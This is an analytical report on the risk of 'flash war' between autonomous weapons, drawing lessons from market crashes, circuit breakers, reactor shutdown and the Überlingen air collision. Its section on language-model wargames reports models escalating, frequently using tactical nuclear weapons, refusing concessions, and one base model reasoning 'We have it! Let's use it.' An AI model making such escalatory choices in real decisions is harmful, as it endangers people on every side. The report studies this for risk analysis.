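States have difficulty reassuring each other that humans check their weapons' decisions, because those checks are invisible from outside. Altmann and Sauer point out that a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may look identical, and the difference may be a box that someone ticks on a screen. Even if a state let inspectors see the software, it could change the settings back within minutes after they left.

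Mutual restraint is harder to sustain if a one-sided advantage is worth more. If the payoff for removing checks against a restrained rival rises from 3 to 5, removing them becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and trust no longer solves it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models choose in such games, presents autonomous weapons in this form, with a defence minister who can gain a decisive edge in the air by accelerating while the rival holds back. In this scenario, Grok 4.1 Fast accelerated and Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits. The same benchmark treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, the type of game shown in the table. The most important thing to know about a real rivalry is probably which of these games it resembles, because reassurance can help in a stag hunt, while a prisoner's dilemma needs limits that each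 side can check.

Schelling's original fear, of attack itself, also applies. Altmann and Sauer think swarms give an advantage to whoever moves first, because they are cheap, risk no pilots and can overwhelm a defence from many directions. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue that autonomous systems could speed up whole operations as well as single engagements. They worry that countries could lose the "security of time", the chance to think that has helped them back away from nuclear war. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz also describes how a fast conventional war could turn nuclear. A country that expects to lose within hours may decide to launch its nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or let local commanders launch them. Horowitz expects countries to be least tempted to do this when they are confident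 that enough of their nuclear weapons would survive a first strike.

### When players let machines decide

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues for the US research institute RAND, describes the best-known attempt to play out the problem of speed, a wargame set in a future Asia. In an interview for RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong explains that China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had autonomous systems. The designers had speculated that robots might destroy one another without anybody much caring, but the simulated conflict escalated until people died, and Wong recalls that "it was a different game after that".

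RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems in its wargame led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve, which suggests that commanders may not tighten control in a crisis. A player who raises the level of autonomy to look determined also removes a human check when mistakes are most dangerous, and the opponent has to guess whether the player meant to send a signal or to remove that check.

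The game is weak evidence about real machines, because people around a table made the decisions and the machines' speed was part of the scenario. It mainly shows what knowledgeable players find plausible. RAND calls the work exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios.

### What language models chose

In wargames with language models, the models play national leaders and take turns without a time limit. These games can indicate how large a model's response is likely to be, which corresponds to *k*, but not how quickly an exchange would escalate beyond its supervisors' ability to intervene.

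In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one model control eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (neutral, invasion and cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

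All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the game. GPT-3.5's average escalation score in the neutral scenario rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in that scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used them in any scenario. GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, chose them about 7% of the time and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

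The scoring makes the general tendency look more alarming than it was. A nuclear action adds 60 points, posturing adds 4 and a de-escalatory action subtracts only 2, so a country needs two de-escalatory actions to offset one act of posturing. GPT-4 averaged 9.78 in the neutral scenario without taking a single violent action. Most of the increases between the beginning and end of the games were not statistically significant. Rivera and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025.

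The behaviour is also easy to change. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But they did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. A rival can also write a prompt that encourages escalation, and the other side cannot read that prompt.

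Other results vary so much that the game's design must matter a great deal. In the geopolitical scenarios of *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models could negotiate, match the opponent or escalate, and they escalated only once in more than 700 decisions. In a sports scenario with equivalent choices, they took the riskiest option 85.6% of the time when facing a loss.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises against each other and themselves. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight available options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadline limited the number of turns but did not reduce the time the models had to think about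 each one, so this difference does not show how time pressure affects individual decisions. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate.

The results from simulated accidents are more relevant to flash war. The game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew about the change. A player's action reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases an accident had raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to that level.

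By contrast, the opposing AI players in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) repeatedly found ways out of a border dispute, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version just a few times and let players write their own moves, so they don't claim to know the cause. In an essay for War on the Rocks, a US commentary site, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had blamed AI escalation on training texts full of coercion and deterrence theory. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), both the models and the human participants generally chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that an unfolding crisis accounts for some of the escalation, whether people or models are playing.

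Restraint can be dangerous too. NSI's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a game in which people playing China attacked outlying islands when an AI playing the US security council signalled that it wanted to minimise confrontation. They backed down against a more aggressive human council. The Chinese team consisted of Americans, so the game is weak evidence of how Beijing would act, but it suggests that a low *k* can invite attack if the opponent knows about it.

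### The sceptics' case

Political leaders rarely want a machine to decide whether their country goes to war. Horowitz argues that many predictions of escalation assume that states will limit their own choices, which leaders usually try hard to avoid. Armed forces also want their weapons to work, and he cites the difficulty of validating AI as a major obstacle to its use in the US military.

Neither the Iraqi attack on the *Stark* nor the *Vincennes*'s shooting down of an airliner led to war between the countries involved. Leaders had days to decide what each incident meant. A clash between swarms might similarly end with many destroyed drones and a diplomatic protest. The danger of escalation is greater if, in the first 20 seconds, the swarms destroy something whose loss leaders feel they must respond to, such as a warship or a radar that warns of nuclear attack.

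Weapons take longer to reach their targets than share trades take to execute, but this slows an exchange of attacks only if each side waits for an attack to arrive before responding. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to cover ten kilometres, so 20 responses over that distance would take two hours. If both sides wait, a flash war is plausible mainly where weapons are very fast or very close together, or where the attack is electronic. But software may respond as soon as it detects a launch. Both sides could then send everything they have within a few seconds, and the six minutes would help only if someone could still call the drones back through the jamming.

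Some automation slows a crisis. A gun that only shoots down incoming missiles gives the attacker no new attack to respond to, and a ship that survives gives its government less reason to retaliate. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green accept that autonomous systems could help countries gain time, and Horowitz notes that faster detection of a missile launch would give leaders more time to consider it. This depends on the system being purely defensive, because a battery that also fires at the source of an attack gives the other side something new to respond to, which continues the feedback loop.

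According to The Forge, an Australian defence publication, proponents also argue that autonomous weapons are not escalatory because they put fewer soldiers at risk. The RAND game partly supports this argument, since the mood changed when people died. However, Altmann and Sauer expect governments to use force more readily when they have no crews to lose, so there may be more clashes that could escalate.

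Nobody has recorded a flash war, but this is weak evidence against the risk because there have been few opportunities for one. A flash war requires autonomous weapons on both sides, close together and permitted to respond to each other. The drones that struck Zaporizhzhia flew to a place their operators had chosen and did not react to Ukrainian weapons. Altmann and Sauer themselves expect no such escalation when only one side has the technology. Horowitz, writing about AI and nuclear stability more broadly, finds no empirical evidence that could settle the argument.

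### Which agreements could work within seconds

An exchange can halt all trading after a stock market crash. No authority can halt two armies in the same way, as Altmann and Sauer observe, so states would have to agree on safeguards in advance or adopt them alone.

A hotline between leaders, like the one Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis, suits dangers that develop over minutes or hours. In the one-second example, the exchange grows 38-fold before anyone can make a call. A call can still prevent another exchange, provided the leaders know what happened and have reason to believe each other.

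Horowitz proposes an incident agreement for autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement in which the US and Soviet navies exchanged information and gave notice of certain movements. He thinks the Cold War agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly, and that a new one would work best in peacetime. It would be most useful after an accident like those in Payne's games, where the opponent sees an attack and cannot know that nobody ordered it. A state that has just lost a ship is unlikely to believe an unsupported claim that software was responsible.

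Altmann and Sauer, who favor a ban on autonomous weapons, suggest verifying it with secure recorders that store the sensor data and every command between weapon and operator. The same recordings could support a state's claim that an attack was an accident, but the state would have to be willing to hand them over, and they would arrive long after the shooting. Horowitz warns that governments may refuse to share anything that shows a rival how their systems work or helps it improve its own.

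A drone might broadcast a standard, recognisable code to show that it is on patrol or has stopped firing, and the other side's software could quickly respond by holding fire. Both sides would have to program their weapons to obey the code, and an attacker could fake it to get closer. Such signals are therefore more promising for preventing misunderstandings during peacetime patrols than for ending a battle.

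Buffer zones work within seconds because they need no communication. If drones stay 20 kilometres apart, one flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 12 minutes to cross the gap, long enough for a person to look and for a hotline call to begin. A missile travelling at 1,000 metres a second crosses it in 20 seconds, so a buffer against missiles would have to be far wider. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement to limit or prevent encounters between swarms and to put nuclear weapons off limits as targets, but they doubt that any state with such weapons would accept the loss of military capability. Rivals also tend to send their forces to the same disputed strait or border, where a buffer would be most useful and hardest to negotiate.

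According to Breaking Defense, a US news site, two US research organisations, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, held a tabletop game. The resulting report recommends that Washington take the lead on shared rules of behaviour to help American and Chinese uncrewed vehicles avoid collisions. Once such rules are in the software, they apply at machine speed, and a vehicle that keeps its distance is less likely to provoke a response. The rules offer no protection once one side has decided to fight.

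An army can also reduce the danger unilaterally by lowering its own *k*. If its weapons never respond with more than half the force they detect, the exchange dies out as long as the other side's factor stays below two. This cap works from the first second and needs no inspection. But it also limits the response to a deliberate attack, so commanders would need a quick way to lift it, and in a crisis they would face pressure to do so early.

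## Lessons from automated financial markets

Financial markets offer the best-documented examples of rival automated systems reacting to each other too fast for people to intervene. Stock exchanges have tried several safeguards, with mixed results. The best known is the circuit breaker, a rule that automatically pauses activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Military writers often cite market crashes as a warning and sometimes propose circuit breakers for war. The warning is useful, but a trading halt would be much harder for two opposing armies to copy than the limits brokers place on their own software, which one army could adopt alone.

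### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the US stock market temporarily lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and trading volume was almost eight times that of the same period the day before.

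Two US regulators investigated, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). They released their joint findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), quote those findings at length and add their own analysis of individual trades. The trouble started in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index:

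1. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aims to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, absorb the first sales along with other buyers. They rarely hold contracts for long, so they soon sell again, often to each other.
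3. By 2:45:28 the program has sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders waiting in the market cover fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.
4. The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds.
5. Trading resumes at 2:45:33 and prices steady. By 3:08 they are almost back to where they were before the drop.

The selling program contained a feedback loop. Its target was 9% of trading volume, so it sold more when high-frequency traders raised volume by passing contracts back and forth. Over the previous three days, an average of about 99 contracts a second had changed hands. At that pace, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute, and the whole sale would have taken well over two hours. It actually sold about 2,600 a minute, almost five times as many. Its designers had used volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers, but much of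 the volume that afternoon came from traders who didn't want to keep what they bought.

The fast traders and the smaller market makers, who also earn money by buying and reselling, could absorb little of the sale. Their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. Other investors had to take the rest, and they demanded lower prices as the selling continued.

During the five-second pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. It then restarted the market with an auction, as it does each morning. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening, so the pause probably helped mainly by giving software and buyers who were already watching time to submit orders. A single recovery is not enough evidence to determine how much the pause helped.

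The pause also covered only the futures market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls to a set level. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

### Who or what caused it

Waddell & Reed, the firm behind the large sale, objected that its trades were about 1% of the day's volume and had not been disruptive, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The percentage is a weak defence because all the firm's orders were sales and many came within a few minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that, while prices were falling, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, which is close to the 35,000 the program had sold by then.

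It is harder to say whether the high-frequency traders were to blame. Kirilenko and colleagues compared changes in their holdings with changes in price, second by second, and found almost the same pattern during the fall as on the three previous days, while the market makers' pattern changed. The fast software apparently behaved as usual, in conditions where that behaviour made matters worse, so its designers could have tested it on any ordinary day without seeing a problem.

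Other researchers have pointed to the scattering of trades across many exchanges, a breakdown in the usual link between futures and share prices, and signs of trouble in the order flow hours earlier. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means placing large orders that he intended to cancel, in his case sell orders. US prosecutors said his orders had contributed to the crash, although the 2010 report had not mentioned them. Spoofing works much like a military decoy, since it makes other people's software react to a threat that isn't there.

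Disagreements over what caused the crash affect the military comparison. The crash resembles a flash war if the main cause was software feedback, but is closer to a saturation attack if it was a sale too big for the available buyers. There is evidence for both causes, and the large sale was probably the trigger.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A firm can also lose control of its own software when rivals play no part. On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million after a faulty software update. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the failure, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

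Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg that a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function afterwards. In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the software on one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the installation.

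From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 automated e-mails that named the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server started processing customers' orders with the old code. Without the counter, the code kept trading and turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades, roughly 19,000 for each order.

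Senior staff at Knight noticed almost at once that a huge position was building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop any orders. The monitoring tool did not display account limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times that account's limit.

The technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly. This activated the old code on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

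Knight's staff had 45 minutes, more than 200 times the 12.6-second decision window in the missile example. They could see that something was badly wrong, but they did not understand why and had no instructions on when to disconnect the system. Anyone who supervises fast software probably needs permission to switch it off before finding the cause of a problem.

Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company changed the system involved but, as the SEC notes, did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

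### Where each safeguard acts

US markets now have several layers of protection. Some act inside a single firm, and others bind everyone who trades.

| Safeguard | Who applies it | Threshold | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | The broker, before an order reaches an exchange | Set by each broker for price, size, duplicate orders and total exposure | The software rejects the order |
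| Kill switch | The broker or the exchange | A person's decision, or a preset limit on losses or exposure | The firm's open orders are cancelled and new ones blocked |
| Price bands for single stocks | All US stock exchanges | For most shares above $3: 5% from the recent average price for large companies, 10% for others | No trades outside the band; a five-minute pause if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds |
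| Market-wide halt | All US stock exchanges | A fall in the S&P 500 of 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous day's close | A 15-minute halt at 7% and at 13%, and closure for the day at 20% |

The first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., and the bands for large companies are twice as wide in the last 25 minutes of the day. The "recent average price" is the average over the previous five minutes, so a share can still lose much of its value in a day if it falls gradually.

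Pre-trade limits are the only safeguard in the table that can stop a bad order before it reaches the market. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have them. The rule covers each customer's total exposure as well as the broker's own, because many small orders can add up to a large risk. The broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

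The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's staff had reviewed the company's controls and concluded that they complied, but the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They had not asked what would happen if the software that sends orders to the market malfunctioned. A simple comparison of the orders entering that software with the orders leaving it would have exposed the fault.

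A kill switch is useful once bad orders have started to get through. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown that stopped certain strategies when their losses passed a limit, but the faulty software had no equivalent. Exchanges began to offer kill switches more widely after Knight's failure. A switch that a person must trigger works only if that person recognises the problem and is willing to stop the firm's legitimate business as well.

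The market-wide halt was introduced after the crash of October 1987. It was not triggered on 6 May 2010, when the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow and did not apply after 2:30 p.m. Regulators then lowered the thresholds, switched to the broader S&P 500 and added the protections for single stocks.

### How the safeguards performed

On 24 August 2015, share prices plunged at the opening after a sharp fall in China. The S&P 500 fell by about 5%, too little for a market-wide halt, but the price bands caused 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of the pauses made matters worse. Traders value an exchange-traded fund by adding up the prices of the shares it holds, which they could not do reliably while some of those shares were not trading. They stayed away, the fund's price fell further, and the exchange paused it again. The exchange was following rules that nobody had designed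 for so many pauses at once.

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index crossed both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the market opening, and its loss reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

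As the coronavirus spread in March 2020, falling share prices triggered the US market-wide trading halt on four days: the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The S&P 500 never reached the second threshold, a 13% fall, although it closed 12% down on 16 March. A review by the exchanges concluded that the halts had worked as intended. They worked technically, since all the exchanges stopped and restarted together. It is less clear whether they calmed investors, because the Federal Reserve was also taking emergency measures, and prices on some of those days fell further after the halt.

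Cryptocurrency markets have no market-wide trading halt. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, prices dropped sharply, and within roughly a day trading platforms forcibly closed about $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money. A platform's software does this when a customer's losses approach the value of the collateral. Each forced sale lowers the price and can push the next customer over the limit. Some platforms also closed profitable positions to cover their losses, so traders who had balanced one bet against another were left with only the losing one. Each platform's software was protecting only that platform, not the market as a whole.

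### When a safeguard speeds up the fall

Critics of circuit breakers worry about the magnet effect, in which an approaching halt makes people sell sooner and so brings the halt closer. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risks, reproduces an MIT article about this effect, featuring the finance professor Hui Chen, and draws the general lesson that automated safety measures can cause behaviour that defeats their purpose.

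The reasoning is easy to put in numbers. Suppose that an investor who gets stuck in a halt expects to lose *c*, that selling immediately costs *d*, and that the probability of a halt is *h*. Selling immediately is better if:

*h* × *c* > *d*

If being unable to sell during a trading halt would cost an investor 4% and selling now costs 1%, the investor should sell once the chance of a halt exceeds 25%. Each sale pushes the price closer to the threshold that triggers a halt, which raises the chance of a halt for everyone else. More investors then have a reason to sell, including some who thought the price was already too low.

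The second threshold may have sped up China's two-minute plunge, because it was only two percentage points below the first and reaching it would lock investors in until the next day. But investors also had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency and the expected end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. In a 2003 study of the Taiwan Stock Exchange, Cho, Russell and colleagues found that prices sped up significantly as they approached the upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit, which is the one that matters in a crash.

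Abad and Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain in 2007, where reaching a limit triggers a short auction before trading resumes. The US halts of March 2020 also suggest no such effect, since the market never went on to fall 13% after falling 7%. The effect therefore seems to depend on how the halt is designed. It is likely to be strongest when everyone can see the threshold approaching, the halt is long, and people badly need to act before it starts.

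All three conditions could apply in a war. If commanders knew that their weapons would pause automatically when fighting reached a certain level, they would have a reason to launch as many as possible just before then, especially if they expected the enemy to do the same.

### Who drew the comparison with war

Defense One (2015) made an early comparison between the 2010 flash crash and military automation. It discussed the crash alongside a 1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm and proposed keeping a person in the loop as a "human circuit breaker". The phrase is misleading. Exchanges use automatic circuit breakers because people are too slow, and the pause that preceded the 2010 recovery lasted five seconds.

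Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, is the writer most closely associated with the comparison. His *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) examined how such weapons might fail. His later book *Army of None* retells the Knight story in a chapter on high-frequency trading. According to a review by AI and Faith, the chapter treats trading as a potential analogue because both fields involve fast, adversarial interactions in complex, uncontrolled settings.

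Scharre also pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that the comparison fails in one respect, because markets have circuit breakers and battlefields do not. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said that there is "no rough way to call timeout" in a war. The interviewer, Rodriguez, nevertheless summarises his position as being that a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic and circuit breakers are vital. Circuit breakers can be vital even though war has none, but this makes them more a research problem than a policy.

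Scharre's comparison is strongest on the pressure to be fast. Traders and armies may both feel forced to automate because their rivals have. Kirilenko and colleagues offer some evidence of how this works in markets. High-frequency traders accounted for about 34% of purchases made by accepting a seller's current price, but 58% of the last such purchases before the price rose. They were apparently buying from slower traders who had not yet updated their prices. Slow traders lose a little money each time, so they have a constant incentive to speed up, even if nobody benefits from the race overall.

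*Preventing a flash war*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, is the most direct recent attempt to apply a market safeguard to war. Brown, Gould and Hamilton (an Army officer, a mathematician and a former bond trader) propose an "escalation metric" based on factors such as the growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons. A treaty would require all military AI systems to scale back or pause attacks when the metric rose too quickly, while surveillance continued.

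They call high-frequency algorithms the primary drivers of the flash crash, which overstates the evidence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that more recent studies found the algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The larger problem is that their metric, the number of combatants and fronts, usually changes over hours or days, while a flash war would take seconds or minutes. A circuit breaker based on this metric might still help stop a fast skirmish from becoming a long war, which is a worthwhile but different aim.

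Brown and his co-authors concede that an exchange activates its own circuit breaker and that combat has no such central authority. They also discuss the objection that a pause would help aggressors, who could achieve their aims without crossing the threshold. They would design the metric to detect subtler aggression and let defenders respond in proportion. If that failed, they would accept some short-term tactical defeats to avoid a broader war. A government whose island had just been occupied would probably refuse to accept such a defeat, and a rival who knew this would have little reason to trust it to pause.

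### What carries over

A trading halt works because the exchange carries out the trades. Every E-mini trade goes through one platform, so when its software stopped matching orders, nobody could trade E-minis. Ordinary shares trade on many exchanges, which needed common rules before they could reliably halt together. The crypto platforms have neither a common operator nor common rules. Two armies are in a worse position, because each controls its own weapons and may gain by firing while the other has paused.

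An exchange also sees every order in its own market and can measure a 7% fall to two decimal places. Armies hide their movements, jam each other's sensors and use decoys, so opposing systems could produce different results about whether a threshold had been crossed. If one side's software counted 40 attacks and the other's counted 25, a shared limit of 30 would pause only the first side's system. A neutral sensor network might settle such disputes in peacetime, but in a war an enemy would have good reason to feed it false data or destroy it.

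Exchanges can undo some mistakes, as they did with the most extreme trades of May 2010, although Knight had to bear most of its losses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that market crashes affect only money. A state can pay compensation for a sunken ship but cannot bring back the crew. A safeguard that acts after the first hundred errors may therefore be good enough for a broker but unacceptable for a weapon.

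Military comparisons tend to leave out another advantage of markets, which is that when prices fall far enough, someone usually buys. This is why a five-second pause could be followed by a recovery. Nothing restrains fighting as dependably. An attack may make the other side more cautious, but it also gives that side losses to avenge and may push it to use its remaining weapons before they are destroyed. After a pause, the two armies could resume where they had stopped.

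Safeguards inside one organisation carry over much better, because an army can adopt them without the enemy's consent. Software can make a simple military version of the comparison that Knight failed to make, checking the number of weapons fired against the number of targets approved and stopping if they do not match. A second technician can check that every launcher has received an update. A limit on the rate of fire can block the next shot automatically, instead of relying on somebody to remember a number on a screen.

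Such limits need to cover the whole force. If 50 launchers may each fire twice a minute, together they can fire 100 missiles a minute at the same false alarm without any launcher exceeding its own limit. A similar problem has occurred in markets among firms with no formal connection. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes August 2007, when one or more large funds had to sell their shares quickly and caused losses at many other funds that had independently chosen similar strategies. It also describes a 2026 study by Dou, in which simulated AI traders that could plan ahead learned to create and exploit price bubbles when many others were following price trends. Allied armies that buy the same targeting software could likewise make the same mistake together, even if each has sensible limits.

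Stopping is also riskier for a military force than for a broker. Knight could have disconnected from the market at 9:31 and lost only some business and customer goodwill. If a ship's guns stop because they have fired unusually often, the ship may be in the middle of the kind of attack they were built for. A limit as tight as the one Knight needed could get the ship sunk, so a commander would have to set it well above the firing rate needed against the heaviest attack the crew expects, and it would then catch only the largest malfunctions. The limit can be much tighter for weapons that attack distant targets and can usually wait.

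## Lessons from aircraft, power plants and nuclear warning

Engineers outside finance have also built machines that act faster than their human supervisors, and have had to decide in advance whether the person or the machine makes the final decision. They have divided the work between people and machines differently in reactors, airliners, fighter jets, missile-warning centres and computer networks, and some of those arrangements suit weapons better than others.

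### Reactors shut down before anyone decides

A nuclear reactor's protection system measures temperature, pressure and other quantities through several separate channels. In a common design with four channels, the system shuts the reactor down when readings in any two channels pass a limit, so one broken sensor can neither force a shutdown nor prevent one. Control rods then drop into the core without human approval and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds.

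Reactor designers prefer not to rely on operators at all early in an accident. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association expects a plant's safety functions to work without operator action for the first 30 minutes, and a plant has to justify any exception. The US standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8-2019, sets criteria for the time operators need to diagnose a problem and act on it, and that time must fit within the time available. The AP1000, a newer American design, needs no operator action for 72 hours. Thirty minutes is more than 140 times the 12.6-second decision window in the missile example.

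The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 shows why. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, and about two minutes later the emergency cooling pumps started by themselves. A valve had stuck open and was leaking water, but because of a misleading gauge, the operators believed the system held too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. US plants later rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first working out the cause.

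A nuclear reactor can shut down automatically before its operators decide what to do, because a shut-down reactor is almost always safer than a running one. It still needs cooling because its fuel keeps producing heat. At Fukushima in 2011, three reactors shut down correctly after an earthquake, but their cores melted after a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems. The shutdown did not make the accident worse.

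Holding fire is a safe state for a drone circling a parked vehicle, as shutdown is for a reactor. The drone's designers can copy the reactor rule and make it break off its attack whenever its checks disagree. A ship with what appears to be a missile ten seconds away has no safe state, because firing may kill a friendly crew and holding fire may kill its own. Unlike a reactor, a weapon also faces an enemy who will try to make it hold fire after learning what triggers that response.

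### The Überlingen collision

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with other aircraft and calculates the time to their closest approach. At that altitude it warns of traffic when about 48 seconds remain. At about 35 seconds, the systems on the two aircraft coordinate to select a climb for one and a descent for the other, and the pilots carry out these instructions.

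The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US aviation regulator, gives the sequence in universal time:

- 21:34:42: TCAS warns both crews of traffic.
- 21:34:49: the air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend.
- 21:34:56: TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain obeys. The Tupolev's copilot points out that the system says "climb", but a colleague answers that the controller is guiding them down.
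- 21:35:03: the controller repeats the order to descend.
- 21:35:24: TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster.
- 21:35:32: the aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and everyone on board dies.

By then the Boeing had descended 1,110 feet. If the Tupolev had simply stayed level, the Boeing would have passed well below it.

The controller had less information than TCAS did. The German inquiry, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), found that the controller was working alone at two workstations and attending mostly to a third aircraft. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision warning, and nothing on the screen showed this. A second controller, in Karlsruhe, received a warning more than two minutes before the collision but could not get through by telephone. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent by radio, but the first controller did not take it in, partly because the message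 overlapped with another transmission.

Both crews did what their airlines had taught them. The Boeing's operator trained its pilots to follow TCAS even when the controller told them otherwise. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. Either rule might have worked if everyone had used it, but because the crews followed different rules, both aircraft descended.

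The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) strengthened its rules from November 2003. The version in UK law, in the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the automatic instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless that would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the automatic instruction. The rule also gives the handover a clear beginning and end. Once a pilot reports an automatic instruction, the controller may not try to alter the flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller also stops being responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others affected by its manoeuvre.

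Not every pilot followed the rule. The aviation journalist Learmount reported that a Boeing 767 pilot later climbed on a controller's orders when the collision-avoidance system advised a descent, and passed an Airbus with 400 feet of vertical separation. The European regulator EASA calls the crew's timely response the most important factor in how well the system performs. Engineers revised the software in 2008 so that it could reverse its instructions in more cases when one aircraft does the opposite of what it should.

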